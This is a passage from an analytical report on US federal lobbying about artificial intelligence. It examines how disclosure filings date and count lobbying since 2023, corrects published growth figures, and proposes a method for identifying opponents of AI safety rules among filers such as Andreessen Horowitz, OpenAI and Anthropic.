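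None of these dates is necessarily when Andreessen Horowitz began lobbying on AI, because the firm also has its own lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* shows two registrations for them. One covers only securities, commodities and digital assets, while the other adds several subjects, including "Artificial Intelligence legislation." These lobbyists were already filing reports in 2023, so the firm had probably taken up AI well before it hired BGR. If so, a researcher who used only BGR's registration would date the start of the firm's AI lobbying far too late.

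New contracts are the easiest to date, because they produce a registration with an exact effective date. Lobbyists who are already registered can add a new subject in their next quarterly report. The American Bazaar, for example, dated Andreessen Horowitz's first explicit mention of defense to its report for the third quarter of 2023. If a company's existing lobbyists began working on AI on January 1, the public might not learn of it until April 20, and the report would show only that the work took place sometime in the first quarter.

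Even an effective date can be later than the first contact with an official. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee contacts a member of Congress on June 1 with no plan to do so again. Her employer then asks her to follow up, and the registration's effective date is August 5, the day she makes the second contact. A short campaign can also end before any filing about it is due. For example, a firm hired on June 1 for a thirty-day job has until July 15 to register.

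Because the reports are quarterly, they can't always show whether a company began lobbying on AI before or after a given policy event. Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. A company whose reports first mention AI in the third quarter of 2023 started before the order, and one whose reports first mention it in the first quarter of 2024 probably started after. If the first mention is in the fourth quarter of 2023, the company could have started before or after the order. The third quarter of 2025 is harder to interpret because it includes the Senate's vote against the moratorium on July 1, the launch of Leading the Future in August and the signing of SB 53 on September 29. Quarterly totals can't show which of these came before a rise in lobbying.

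News coverage of lobbying totals comes out weeks after the quarter ends. For example, Quartz (2026) reported on July 21 that Anthropic had spent a record $1.97 million from April through June. A safety group that increased its own lobbying in May 2026 could not have been reacting to that figure, although it might have heard about the lobbying from people in Congress. Claims that one side responded to the other's spending should therefore cite the date when the spending became known, as well as the quarter when it took place.

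### What the filings leave out

Much of what people call lobbying does not count under the LDA. If a company plans a campaign that includes advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives, the cost of the plan counts, but the guidance excludes the cost of the advertisements. The LDA's definition also leaves out other grassroots campaigns, and public relations work counts only if it supports contacts with officials. An opponent of AI safety rules could therefore spend heavily on changing public opinion and still appear inactive in the federal filings.

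Consultants who advise on strategy but do not contact officials may not have to register. If their client has its own registered lobbyists, the client must include the consultants' fees in its reported total when the advice supports lobbying contacts, but it does not name the consultants. A chief executive's trip to Washington also adds to the company's reported expenses, but the form does not list the executive as a lobbyist unless lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time.

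Trade association filings also leave out some members. The association, as the client, has to disclose a member only if the member contributes more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and actively helps direct it. A company could pay $30,000 a month toward an association's lobbying, send it a list of legislative priorities and still not appear on the form. A company that opposed AI rules only through its association would be hard to identify from these filings.

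The form also doesn't record how much access a lobbyist has. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm's reports would show this only as an entry for the White House Office, the same entry a company would make after a single meeting.

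What registered lobbyists do report seems fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks a sample every year. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors sampled 101 of the 71,497 reports that lobbyists filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, leaving out those that showed no activity or less than $5,000. They interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents supporting the main entries. They estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, all their issue codes for 87% and all the individual lobbyists for 80%, with margins of error of up to 10 percentage points. A missing document does not prove that an entry was wrong, since the law does not require lobbyists to keep such records.

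The auditors also estimated that 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. They did not check the free-text description of specific issues against documents, and most AI lobbying can be identified only from that description. An organization that lobbied on AI but wrote only "technology policy" could have passed the audit.

Enforcement is light. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, congressional officials referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of those cases. The office reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. New registrants usually start reporting on time, though. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 97% filed a report for the quarter in which they first registered.

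These audits cannot measure "shadow lobbying," or attempts to influence policy without registering. Some unregistered lobbyists break the law, but others stay below the time or money thresholds for registration. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) criticized the audit for 2013 for showing nothing about people who had never registered. The 2026 audit has the same gap because the law does not require GAO to look for them. This gap can distort estimates of when opposition began as well as how large it was. If a company relied on unregistered advisers throughout 2023 and hired its first registered lobbyist in March 2024, it would appear from its filings to have organized after SB 1047 was introduced, even though it had started in 2023.

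## The rise in organizations lobbying on AI since 2023

Several groups have searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, and all found that the number of organizations lobbying on it rose steeply in 2023 and kept growing. At least three-quarters of the organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 had done so by the end of September, a month before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, so the order did not start the rise. The totals differ widely because the groups searched for different words and counted different things, and some reported growth rates are wrong.

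### How many organizations

News reports often quote the count by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. Its *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* gives figures for the first nine months of 2023, and journalists have since published its totals for whole years. Public Citizen has made two counts, one by Cheng and Tanglis (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* and a later one by Tanglis and O'Grady.

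| Year | OpenSecrets | Cheng and Tanglis | Tanglis and O'Grady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 270 | – |
| 2020 | – | 297 | 315 |
| 2021 | – | 262 | 283 |
| 2022 | 158 | 272 | 304 |
| 2023 | 451–460 | 566 | 594 |
| 2024 | 648 | – | 821 |
| 2025 | – | – | 1,024 |

Published figures for OpenSecrets' count of organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 differ, probably because some lobbyists file late or amend their reports. The count is 451 in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024), 460 in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, and 458 in TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The count for the first quarter of 2023 also rose, from 123 in an early article on The Internet Patrol to 129 in a later one by OpenSecrets. Politico counted nearly 140 for the same quarter,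 according to *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (Izaguirre, 2023).

The three annual series show nearly the same increase in the number of organizations lobbying on AI from 2022 to 2023. OpenSecrets found about 300 more organizations, Cheng and Tanglis found 294 more, and Tanglis and O'Grady found 290 more. The growth rates differ much more, at 190%, 108% and 95%, mostly because the searches had found different numbers of organizations in 2022 (158, 272 and 304).

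These are net increases, so they don't show turnover. OpenSecrets found more than 330 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 but not in 2022, as Cheng and Tanglis note. That means at most 130 did so in both years, and at least 28 of the 158 organizations from 2022 no longer mentioned AI in 2023.

### Why the counts differ

OpenSecrets searched the filings for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to the newsletter item *AI Lobby Expands*. Cheng and Tanglis searched for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", then removed false matches. Their search terms also match filings by carmakers and trucking companies that were lobbying on self-driving vehicles years before ChatGPT, which probably explains most of the extra organizations in their 2022 count. They could also have missed some filings, because an entry that read only "AI policy" would not have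 matched if they searched for "(AI)" with the brackets.

Tanglis and O'Grady kept autonomous vehicles and facial recognition in their search and added data centers and a few terms such as "large language model". Compared with the earlier report, the new terms raised the count of organizations by about 12% for 2022 but only 5% for 2023. A broader search can therefore make growth look slower, because it can add proportionally more organizations to the starting year.

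Tanglis and O'Grady also combined some parent companies with their subsidiaries, counting the driverless car company Waymo as part of Google and the software company Red Hat as part of IBM. This lowers the number of clients without removing any lobbying. It can also change the apparent date of a company's first AI lobbying, since either the parent or the subsidiary may have started years before the other.

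*AI Lobby Expands* compared the more than 550 organizations that OpenSecrets found in the first half of 2024 with 460 for all of 2023, a rise of about 20%. This understates the growth, because the full-year total includes organizations that lobbied only in the second half. OpenSecrets counted 129 organizations in the first quarter of 2023 and 235 in the second, so the total for that half-year was between 235 (if every first-quarter organization continued) and 364 (if none did). The number of organizations therefore grew by at least 50% from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2024, and could have grown by well over 100%.

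### Lobbyists, clients and pairs of the two

Public Citizen's reports also count lobbyists, both as individuals and as lobbyist-client pairs. If a bank has five people lobbying on AI and an insurer hires two of them to do the same, there are two clients, five lobbyists and seven pairs. The number of pairs rises when a client puts more people on the issue or when a lobbyist takes on another AI client.

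Tanglis and O'Grady give both figures for 2020 to 2025. The percentage changes here come from their totals.

| Year | Lobbyists | Change | Lobbyist-client pairs | Change | AI lobbyists as share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | – | 1,669 | – | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | −3% | 1,617 | −3% | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 1,672 | +3% | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 3,555 | +113% | 17% |
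| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 4,792 | +35% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 6,110 | +28% | 26% |

Lobbying on AI kept growing quickly in 2025, although the number of lobbyists grew much more slowly than in the two years before. The number of clients grew by 25% and the number of lobbyist-client pairs by 28%. Lobbyists who already worked on AI were taking on more clients, and the average rose from about 1.5 each in 2024 to 1.7 in 2025. The number of lobbyists can also only rise so far, since Washington had only 13,699 registered lobbyists of any kind in 2025.

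Clients assigned an average of 5.5 lobbyists each to AI in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025, so nearly all of the growth in client-lobbyist pairs came from having more clients. The average is a poor guide to any single company, but overall the growth came mainly from organizations new to AI lobbying. An organization's first filing that mentions AI is easier to date than a gradual increase by one that was already lobbying on it.

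The number of individual lobbyists working on AI grew by more than 60% between 2023 and 2025, although comparing the totals announced in the two Public Citizen reports gives growth of about 5%. Cheng and Tanglis announced "more than 3,400 lobbyists" for 2023, but that figure counts pairs, while the more than 3,500 that Tanglis and O'Grady announced for 2025 counts people. Cheng and Tanglis found 2,136 individual lobbyists in 2023, close to the later report's figure of 2,210 for that year.

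The number of federal lobbyists grew by only about 1,000 from 2022 to 2025, while the number who mentioned AI in their filings rose by more than 2,200. The number who never mentioned AI therefore fell by about 1,200. Many of the new AI lobbyists were probably established lobbyists who had started lobbying on AI or merely mentioning it.

### Money

Bloomberg Government tracks how much outside lobbying firms earn from work reported in filings that match its list of AI keywords. The firms earned almost $130 million from this work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter. Their total since 2019 was almost $420 million, nearly $300 million of it earned since the start of 2023. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 through 2022, or about $30 million a year, so the firms earned more in 2025 than in those four years combined.

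This series has the broadest search. Its 33 terms include "internet of things", "big data", "robotics", "smart glasses" and "GPU", the type of chip that trains most AI models, but not "data center", so it could include a manufacturer whose lobbyist worked on security standards for connected thermostats. If a filing lists several subjects, Bloomberg Government counts the whole fee. It leaves out filings by organizations with their own lobbyists, so the $130 million doesn't include the salaries of OpenAI's or Microsoft's staff lobbyists.

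OpenSecrets has published much larger sums. The organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year, but that total covers all issues, as Cheng and Tanglis point out. The Internet Patrol described the same kind of total for early 2023, $94 million, as money spent "lobbying on AI-related issues", which almost certainly overstates spending on AI lobbying many times over. Henshall noted that nobody knows how much went to AI.

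### The newest figures

Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, as Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. The 36% figure is usable, but the $53 million is not comparable with the $37.2 million reported for the previous quarter, so the two totals don't show a 40% jump in three months. A 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet Bloomberg Government called $37.2 million a record at the end of that year. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) still gave $130 million for all of 2025. The analysts probably changed their method before June.

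Oprysko reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time that quarter, many with no particular legislation in mind. Some wanted to sell AI tools to federal agencies. One of these, the startup Coretsu, paid outside firms more than any other client except Microsoft. Others only wanted to keep up with events in Washington.

Later figures for 2026 cover narrower groups. *Data Center Energy Concerns Drive Federal Lobbying To Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reports that more than 200 entities lobbied from April to June on proposals about data centers' electricity demand. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts first-half lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million, on all issues. The most recent total is for July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia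 together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. Three companies cannot represent more than a thousand clients, but these figures give no sign that growth in lobbying spending among the leading AI firms had stalled by the autumn.

### Percentages and totals to correct

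The most misleading error is in the figure for 2024, when the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose 41%, from 458 to 648. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* reported the rise as 141%, presumably because 648 is 141% of 458. Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* repeated the figure and also presented it as a 141% rise in AI companies' spending. A 141% rise in the number of organizations would have brought the total above 1,100. Since SB 1047 was before California's legislature for much of 2024, a reader who believed the higher figure might easily take it for a national backlash against the bill.

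The number of clients grew by 108% in 2023. The Hill reported 120%, which was the growth in lobbyist-client pairs, and the same article gave 3,140 pairs instead of 3,410. Public Citizen's report counts 931 lobbyists who contacted the White House in late 2023. Its press release gives 921, but only 931 fits the 188% increase in both documents. The number of data center lobbyists rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. That is an increase of 497%, as in the PDF of Tanglis and O'Grady's report, but the web version gives 449%.

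Two figures for the technology industry's share also need adjusting. Cheng and Tanglis put it at 16% of clients in 2023, but 99 of their 566 clients is 17%. Tanglis and O'Grady write that software companies' 1,448 lobbyists were 30% of all AI lobbyists in 2025, but they were 29% of those working for corporate clients and 24% of the total of 6,110 pairs. Issue One's analysis gives the period for its $41.8 million as April to June in the subtitle but January to June in the body. The daily average of about $230,000 matches only the longer period.

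### When the turn came

OpenSecrets' quarterly counts for 2023 show when AI lobbying began to rise more precisely than annual totals can, because several early events in the AI policy debate fell in different quarters.

| Quarter | Events | Organizations lobbying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 129 |
| April–June 2023 | Congress holds hearings on AI; AI company heads sign the extinction statement | 235 |
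| July–September 2023 | AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House; Wiener outlines his California bill | 323 |

The largest of these increases came between the first and second quarters, when 106 more organizations reported lobbying on AI, a rise of 82%. Another 88 joined in the third quarter. By the end of September, the total for the year was over 350, more than double the figure for all of 2022. OpenSecrets later counted about 458 organizations for the whole year, so at most a quarter of them first reported lobbying on AI after September.

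The rise probably did not begin much before 2023. Tanglis and O'Grady describe AI lobbying as largely flat through the end of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before then. Izaguirre counted just over 30 groups that first mentioned AI in the last quarter of 2022 or the first quarter of 2023. Some of them could have started in October or November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It is harder to tell whether the first quarter of 2023 was already unusual. That quarter had 129 organizations, compared with 158 in all of 2022, but a single quarter nearly always has fewer than a full year, so a fair comparison would need the quarterly counts for 2022.

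These dates place the start of the general rise in AI lobbying before the voluntary commitments of July 21, 2023, which were the first gain of any kind for safety advocates, and before Biden's executive order of October 30. SB 1047 and the later state laws came too late to have started it. Axios (2023) also reported on October 26, four days before the order, that dozens of companies had hired or kept lobbying firms to talk to lawmakers about AI.

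Cheng and Tanglis nevertheless attribute part of the growth in 2023 to the order. Their best evidence is the number of lobbyists who reported contacting the White House about AI, which rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. But they write that the number rose dramatically in every quarter, and the order came a month into the fourth. Unless lobbyists anticipated the order, it cannot explain the spring and summer increases. It may have added to lobbying in November and December, especially at the departments it assigned work to, such as Commerce and Health and Human Services.

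Some of these organizations could have been reacting to a threat. Cheng and Tanglis cite a Politico article from June 20, 2023, in which the White House said its staff were meeting regularly to develop an AI strategy. A company that lobbied the White House that summer might have been trying to weaken Biden's executive order on AI before he signed it, to strengthen it, or to secure a role for its own products in government. A company trying to weaken the order would have been reacting to a threat.

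The quarterly figures also don't rule out the main rival explanations for the turn. GPT-4, the hearings and the extinction statement all came between March and the end of May 2023, and members of Congress introduced at least 48 bills to regulate AI over the year, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count quoted by OpenSecrets. New products, government attention and the threat of regulation could each have produced a jump in the second quarter. The delay of four to seven months after ChatGPT's release does little to separate these explanations, because some companies would have needed time to decide that the technology mattered to them and to find a lobbyist.

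The organizations were also too varied for the timing to be much evidence about opposition. Google, Meta, the Chamber of Commerce and a teachers' union all lobbied on a bill to require labels on AI-generated media, while universities such as Harvard and Stanford lobbied for a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. Cheng and Tanglis classified 53 of the 566 clients in 2023 as educational institutions and 63 as advocacy or research groups.

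### Growth after 2023

After the first jump, Tanglis and O'Grady's count of clients grew by 38% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The number of clients added each year fell only slowly, from 290 in 2023 to 227 in 2024 and 203 in 2025. This fits the business explanation, with its gradual spread and eventual slowdown, better than a series of sudden responses to laws.

The client totals give little support to the allies explanation, that opponents spent more because Trump's election had improved their chances. If this explained much of the growth, more organizations should have started lobbying on AI in 2025 than in 2024, but fewer did. The evidence on spending is less clear. Lobbying firms' AI income was 38% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government, so some clients may have responded to the new administration by spending more, which a count of clients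 would not show.

Part of the later growth came from data centers. Tanglis and O'Grady found 74 lobbyists who mentioned them in 2023, six more than the year before, so data centers contributed almost nothing to the initial rise that year. The number then more than doubled to 153 in 2024 and reached 406 in 2025. A researcher who used this series to date the opposition would have to exclude data center lobbying first. Most of the growth would remain, since 90% of the AI lobbyists in 2025 worked on filings that mentioned AI by name.

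AI lobbying by organizations other than companies and their trade groups grew at least as fast as corporate lobbying. Corporate interests accounted for 85% of lobbyist-client pairs in 2023, by Cheng and Tanglis's count, and 82% in 2025, by Tanglis and O'Grady's. The difference is small enough to have come from the change in search terms. Still, a roughly constant share fits better with unions, universities and advocacy groups taking up the issue at about the same pace as business than with a mainly corporate mobilization against regulation, which should have raised the corporate share.

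The totals could still include a smaller reaction. If 30 companies had begun lobbying in Washington in 2024 because they feared Congress would copy SB 1047, they would have made up about an eighth of that year's net gain in clients. The annual count would be the same if 30 hospitals had joined instead.

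## Telling opponents of AI safety rules from others who lobby on AI

Most of the roughly 1,000 clients that lobbied on AI in 2025 probably had no position on AI safety rules, and some wanted stricter ones. Researchers therefore have to identify the opponents before they can determine when the opposition appeared.

### Six reasons to lobby on AI

Organizations that lobby on AI fall roughly into six groups.

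| Group | What it wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of safety rules | To defeat, weaken or block binding rules | Andreessen Horowitz, which backed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
| Safety advocates | Binding rules or oversight to reduce severe risks | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Copyright holders | Control over, or payment for, the use of their work in training AI | Recording Industry Association of America |
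| Unions and consumer groups | Protection for workers, children and customers | Public Citizen |
| Firms seeking contracts or subsidies | Government purchases, or help with power and construction | Palantir, Oracle |
| Firms watching events | Early notice of policies that might affect them | The first-time clients of early 2026 that had no bill in mind |

Copyright holders can spend heavily on AI lobbying without taking any part in the fight over safety. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount Bloomberg Government compared to Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said the group was warning the White House and Congress against weaker intellectual property protection. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders have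 also brought at least 41 lawsuits against AI companies, but they could get everything they want without anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Consumer groups are closer to safety advocates. Public Citizen, which published the count by Tanglis and O'Grady, wants Congress to reject "blanket preemption", as many safety advocates do. It also wants Congress to protect workers and refuse to bail out AI investors. A researcher who counted it as a safety advocate would be right about its position on state AI laws but wrong about most of its reasons.

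Companies that lobby for contracts or infrastructure may not care much about safety rules either way. Amazon reported more than $4 million of lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, on subjects that included data centers, "grid modernization" and "energy production", according to Spotlight PA (2026). Oracle reported more than $2 million, part of it for "power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers." Palantir, whose software the government uses for surveillance and defense, had 16 lobbyists working on AI and about $1 billion in federal contracts that year.

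An organization that lobbies on AI can fit more than one group. The International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers hired a Washington lobbying firm in late 2025, and its chief executive told Bloomberg Government she had decided it needed a stronger presence in the United States because of the fast-moving debates on AI. The association could be classified as a copyright holder, an organization monitoring events, or both. Classifying what an organization did on a particular bill is therefore safer than permanently assigning the whole organization to one group.

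### Why sector is a poor guide to position

Tanglis and O'Grady sorted AI lobbying by industry, counting lobbyist-client pairs. The shares below come from their total of 6,110 pairs.

| Type of client in 2025 | Clients | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services companies | 200 | 1,448 | 24% |
| Media and entertainment companies | 54 | 434 | 7% |
| Financial services companies | 58 | 382 | 6% |
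| Other companies and corporate trade groups | – | 2,752 | 45% |
| Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients | – | 1,094 | 18% |

Companies and their trade groups account for 82% of the pairs. That share doesn't measure the size of the opposition, because it includes Walmart, the medical device maker Medtronic and the American Hospital Association, each with about 30 lobbyists on AI. It also includes Anthropic, which has supported some safety rules.

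Sorting the clients by sector doesn't separate the sides either. The media and entertainment sector includes Meta and Google, which build AI models, along with News Corp, Netflix and Spotify, which have copyrights or licenses to protect. Financial services includes Andreessen Horowitz along with credit card issuers and cryptocurrency companies. Tanglis and O'Grady also identified 57 clients in the defense industry, but they spread them over several sectors.

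A sector total would also hide a large change by a single opponent. Andreessen Horowitz had 42 lobbyists on AI in 2025, but they made up only 0.7% of all pairs. If the firm had doubled that number in response to a bill, the national total would have risen by less than 1%.

### A procedure for classifying filers

The federal forms don't ask filers for their position, but a few give it anyway. ProPublica reproduces one registration that gives its purpose as "Support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." Another filer in ProPublica's database listed the AI Labeling Act of 2023 and a proposed framework for regulating AI, along with "issues related to mitigating catastrophic risks". That wording strongly suggests a safety advocate, though the filer doesn't state a position on either measure.

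Descriptions of the client are less helpful. The Alliance for the Future's federal registration lists "Nonprofit advocacy on artificial intelligence issues", and Encode's lists "Advocacy related to commonsense, bipartisan artificial intelligence policy". A reader could not tell from these descriptions that the Alliance for the Future campaigned against SB 1047 and Encode campaigned for it.

A researcher could combine the filings with public statements in five steps:

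1. Split each quarterly report into its separate entries on AI, and note the client, the quarter and any bill numbers.
2. Pick out the entries that concern safety rules. Start with bill numbers, then search for phrases such as "preemption", "moratorium", "frontier" and "catastrophic". Put the other entries under copyright, procurement, energy or whatever else they cover.
3. Decide whether each measure would create a safety rule or block one. Do this before looking at who lobbied on it.
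4. Look for a dated statement by the client about that measure, such as a letter to a committee, testimony or a press release. Record support, opposition, support with conditions, or no position.
5. Count the client as an opponent on that measure only if it reported lobbying on it and publicly opposed the rule (or supported blocking it). Leave the client unclassified if either is missing.

Two people should do this separately and compare their results, because many of the decisions are matters of judgment.

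Searching for the phrases in the second step only identifies possible opponents. The privacy group EPIC fights preemption, so a search for "preemption" would return EPIC as well as companies that want Congress to override state laws. "Moratorium" can mean the proposed ban on state AI laws or a halt to building data centers, and a company might oppose one and support the other.

It would be better to record lobbying on chip export controls separately from lobbying on safety rules, then check whether including it changes the result. Many safety advocates favor limits on selling advanced chips to China, but so do people concerned mainly with military competition. If a researcher counted resistance to export controls as opposition to safety rules, a chip exporter could be classified as an opponent without ever having lobbied on a safety bill.

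This procedure will miss some opponents. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 would fail the second step because it is vague, even if OpenAI's public position was clear. A company that opposed a bill only in private meetings would fail the fourth step. The count is therefore a minimum, and it is probably least accurate for the early years, before many companies had taken public positions.

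Reading today's positions into old lobbying filings would make the opposition look older than the evidence supports. If a company first came out against state AI laws in May 2025, for example, that statement is not evidence of what its lobbyists wanted in 2023.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and a divided trade association

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. It offered to support SB 1047 if California's legislature amended the bill, and later wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. But Anthropic also has ordinary commercial interests as a seller of AI models. According to congress.wiki, one outside firm has lobbied for the company on AI infrastructure, export controls and government procurement standards.

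Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic and OpenAI in "Big AI", a small set of companies and investors that spend money to shape regulation. That grouping suits a study of corporate influence on democracy, but a study of opposition to safety rules needs to separate the two companies because they have backed different policies. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes political divisions within the industry.

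Under the five steps, Anthropic would count as a supporter of SB 53 and a conditional supporter of SB 1047, while its work on procurement would go under contracts. The procedure records positions, not motives, so a company that lobbies for a rule out of self-interest, perhaps because the rule burdens competitors, would still not count as an opponent.

OpenAI's positions have varied more. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that in 2024 it publicly supported a Senate bill that would authorize an AI Safety Institute to set national standards. That August it opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it supported the moratorium on state AI laws. A company could consistently hold all three positions if it wanted federal standards but no state mandates, since a government institute can publish standards without requiring anyone to follow them.

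Support for a single federal standard is harder to classify. The largest AI companies generally prefer one to separate state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. A company could favor a federal standard and still support safety rules if the standard would bind developers as strictly as the state laws it replaced. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting any federal safety duties in their place, so support for it is fairly clear evidence of opposition. Support for a future bill that combined preemption with binding duties would need a separate judgment.

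OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future. His donations are evidence of his own views, and treating them as evidence of OpenAI's position would require evidence that he was acting for the company.

Trade associations raise the opposite problem, because one filer represents many companies. The Data Center Coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it hired lobbyists to contact the White House and other agencies about data centers. Its members disagree about state AI laws, but they all need data centers and electricity. The coalition's lobbying should therefore be classified as infrastructure lobbying, not as evidence of any member's view of safety rules.

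If such an association signed a letter in favor of preemption, it would count as an opponent on that measure, but its members would not unless they had taken the same position themselves. This matters most for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had 91 lobbyists on AI in 2025, more than any other client. Treating every member of the Chamber as an opponent would count one organization's decision thousands of times.

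### Who registered first

The table lists the earliest available dates for five companies and five safety groups, using the effective dates of registrations where possible. Not all of the companies oppose AI safety rules.

| Company | Earliest federal lobbying date | Safety group | Earliest federal lobbying date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | January 1, 2023 for its own lobbyists; first AI entry unknown | Future of Life Institute | About the end of 2020, probably on AI |
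| Anthropic | January 23, 2023, through an outside firm | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | September 11, 2023, with its own lobbyists |
| OpenAI | October 3, 2023, with its own lobbyist | Center for AI Policy | By December 2023, with its own lobbyists |
| Meta | Before 2023; first AI entry unknown | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Probably early 2024 |
| Nvidia | By 2024; first AI entry unknown | Encode | March 1, 2025, with its own lobbyists |

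The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was probably the first of the five safety groups to lobby in Washington. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills its lobbyists worked on, starting with a spending act that became law in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. The other bills mostly concern science, competition with China and agency budgets, so the lobbying probably covered AI but may have covered other subjects too. According to ProPublica, a later contract explicitly covers "artificial intelligence policy issues".

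None of the bills on the list would have imposed binding rules on AI developers. They could have funded research or standards that the institute wanted, but they gave AI companies little to organize against, so they don't show that the safety side started the conflict in 2020.

Among companies whose main business is AI, Anthropic has the earliest exact start date for lobbying. Its outside firm began work less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, before safety advocates had won anything. But on the evidence above, Anthropic isn't an opponent of safety rules, so its early start is better evidence of when the AI industry began lobbying in Washington than of when the opposition did.

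The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's registration took effect 22 days before OpenAI's. The gap is too short to show that either was reacting to the other, since organizations usually need weeks to hire a lobbyist. Both registrations came between the voluntary commitments of July 2023 and Biden's executive order that October. OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, came from Microsoft and registered to work on AI research and development (Oprysko, 2023, *OpenAI registers to lobby*).

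OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, almost five months before Park's start date. The filings also missed activity on the safety side. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that both sides had until then competed for influence largely through think tanks and congressional fellowships. A registration date is therefore a poor measure of when either side first tried to influence Congress.

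AI safety groups and AI companies had similar lobbying budgets at first. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023, Borderlon reports. Anthropic spent $210,000 in all of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and OpenAI spent $260,000. The Center for AI Policy's spending did not rise sharply afterwards. It reported about $78,000 for the first quarter of 2025, and its total since December 2023 was about $484,000, according to Legis1.

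The registration date for Americans for Responsible Innovation is less certain than most of the others. A registration in ProPublica's database on "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence" probably belongs to the group. A first-quarter report followed, most likely for 2024. Encode's registration date of March 2025 is exact but misleading about when the group became active, since it had campaigned for SB 1047 in California the year before.

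The most important missing date is when Andreessen Horowitz first reported lobbying on AI. Its own lobbyists were registered from January 1, 2023, before safety advocates had made any gains, but one of the firm's two registrations for them doesn't cover AI. If the firm reported lobbying on AI legislation in the first half of 2023, it was doing so before the voluntary commitments. If it first reported this in 2024, its AI lobbying could have been a reaction to Biden's order or to SB 1047. Reading its quarterly reports for 2023 and 2024 should settle the date, and the same search would work for Meta and Nvidia.

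Three lobbying registrations took effect within two weeks of each other in early 2025. The Alliance for the Future's contract with an outside firm took effect on February 17, four weeks after President Trump took office. Andreessen Horowitz's contract with BGR Government Affairs and Encode's own registration both took effect on March 1. A friendlier government may have encouraged the two opponents of safety rules, the Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz, to spend more, or they may have been preparing for the moratorium that the House passed in May. Encode, which is on the other side, could have been responding to the same changes. Three registrations are too few to prove any of this, and new lobbying contracts are common at the start of a new Congress.

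Most of the newcomers with known dates registered within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and it isn't known when the companies already in Washington began lobbying on AI. These dates therefore don't support the idea that one side arrived first and the other reacted.

### What the companies spent and what they spent it on

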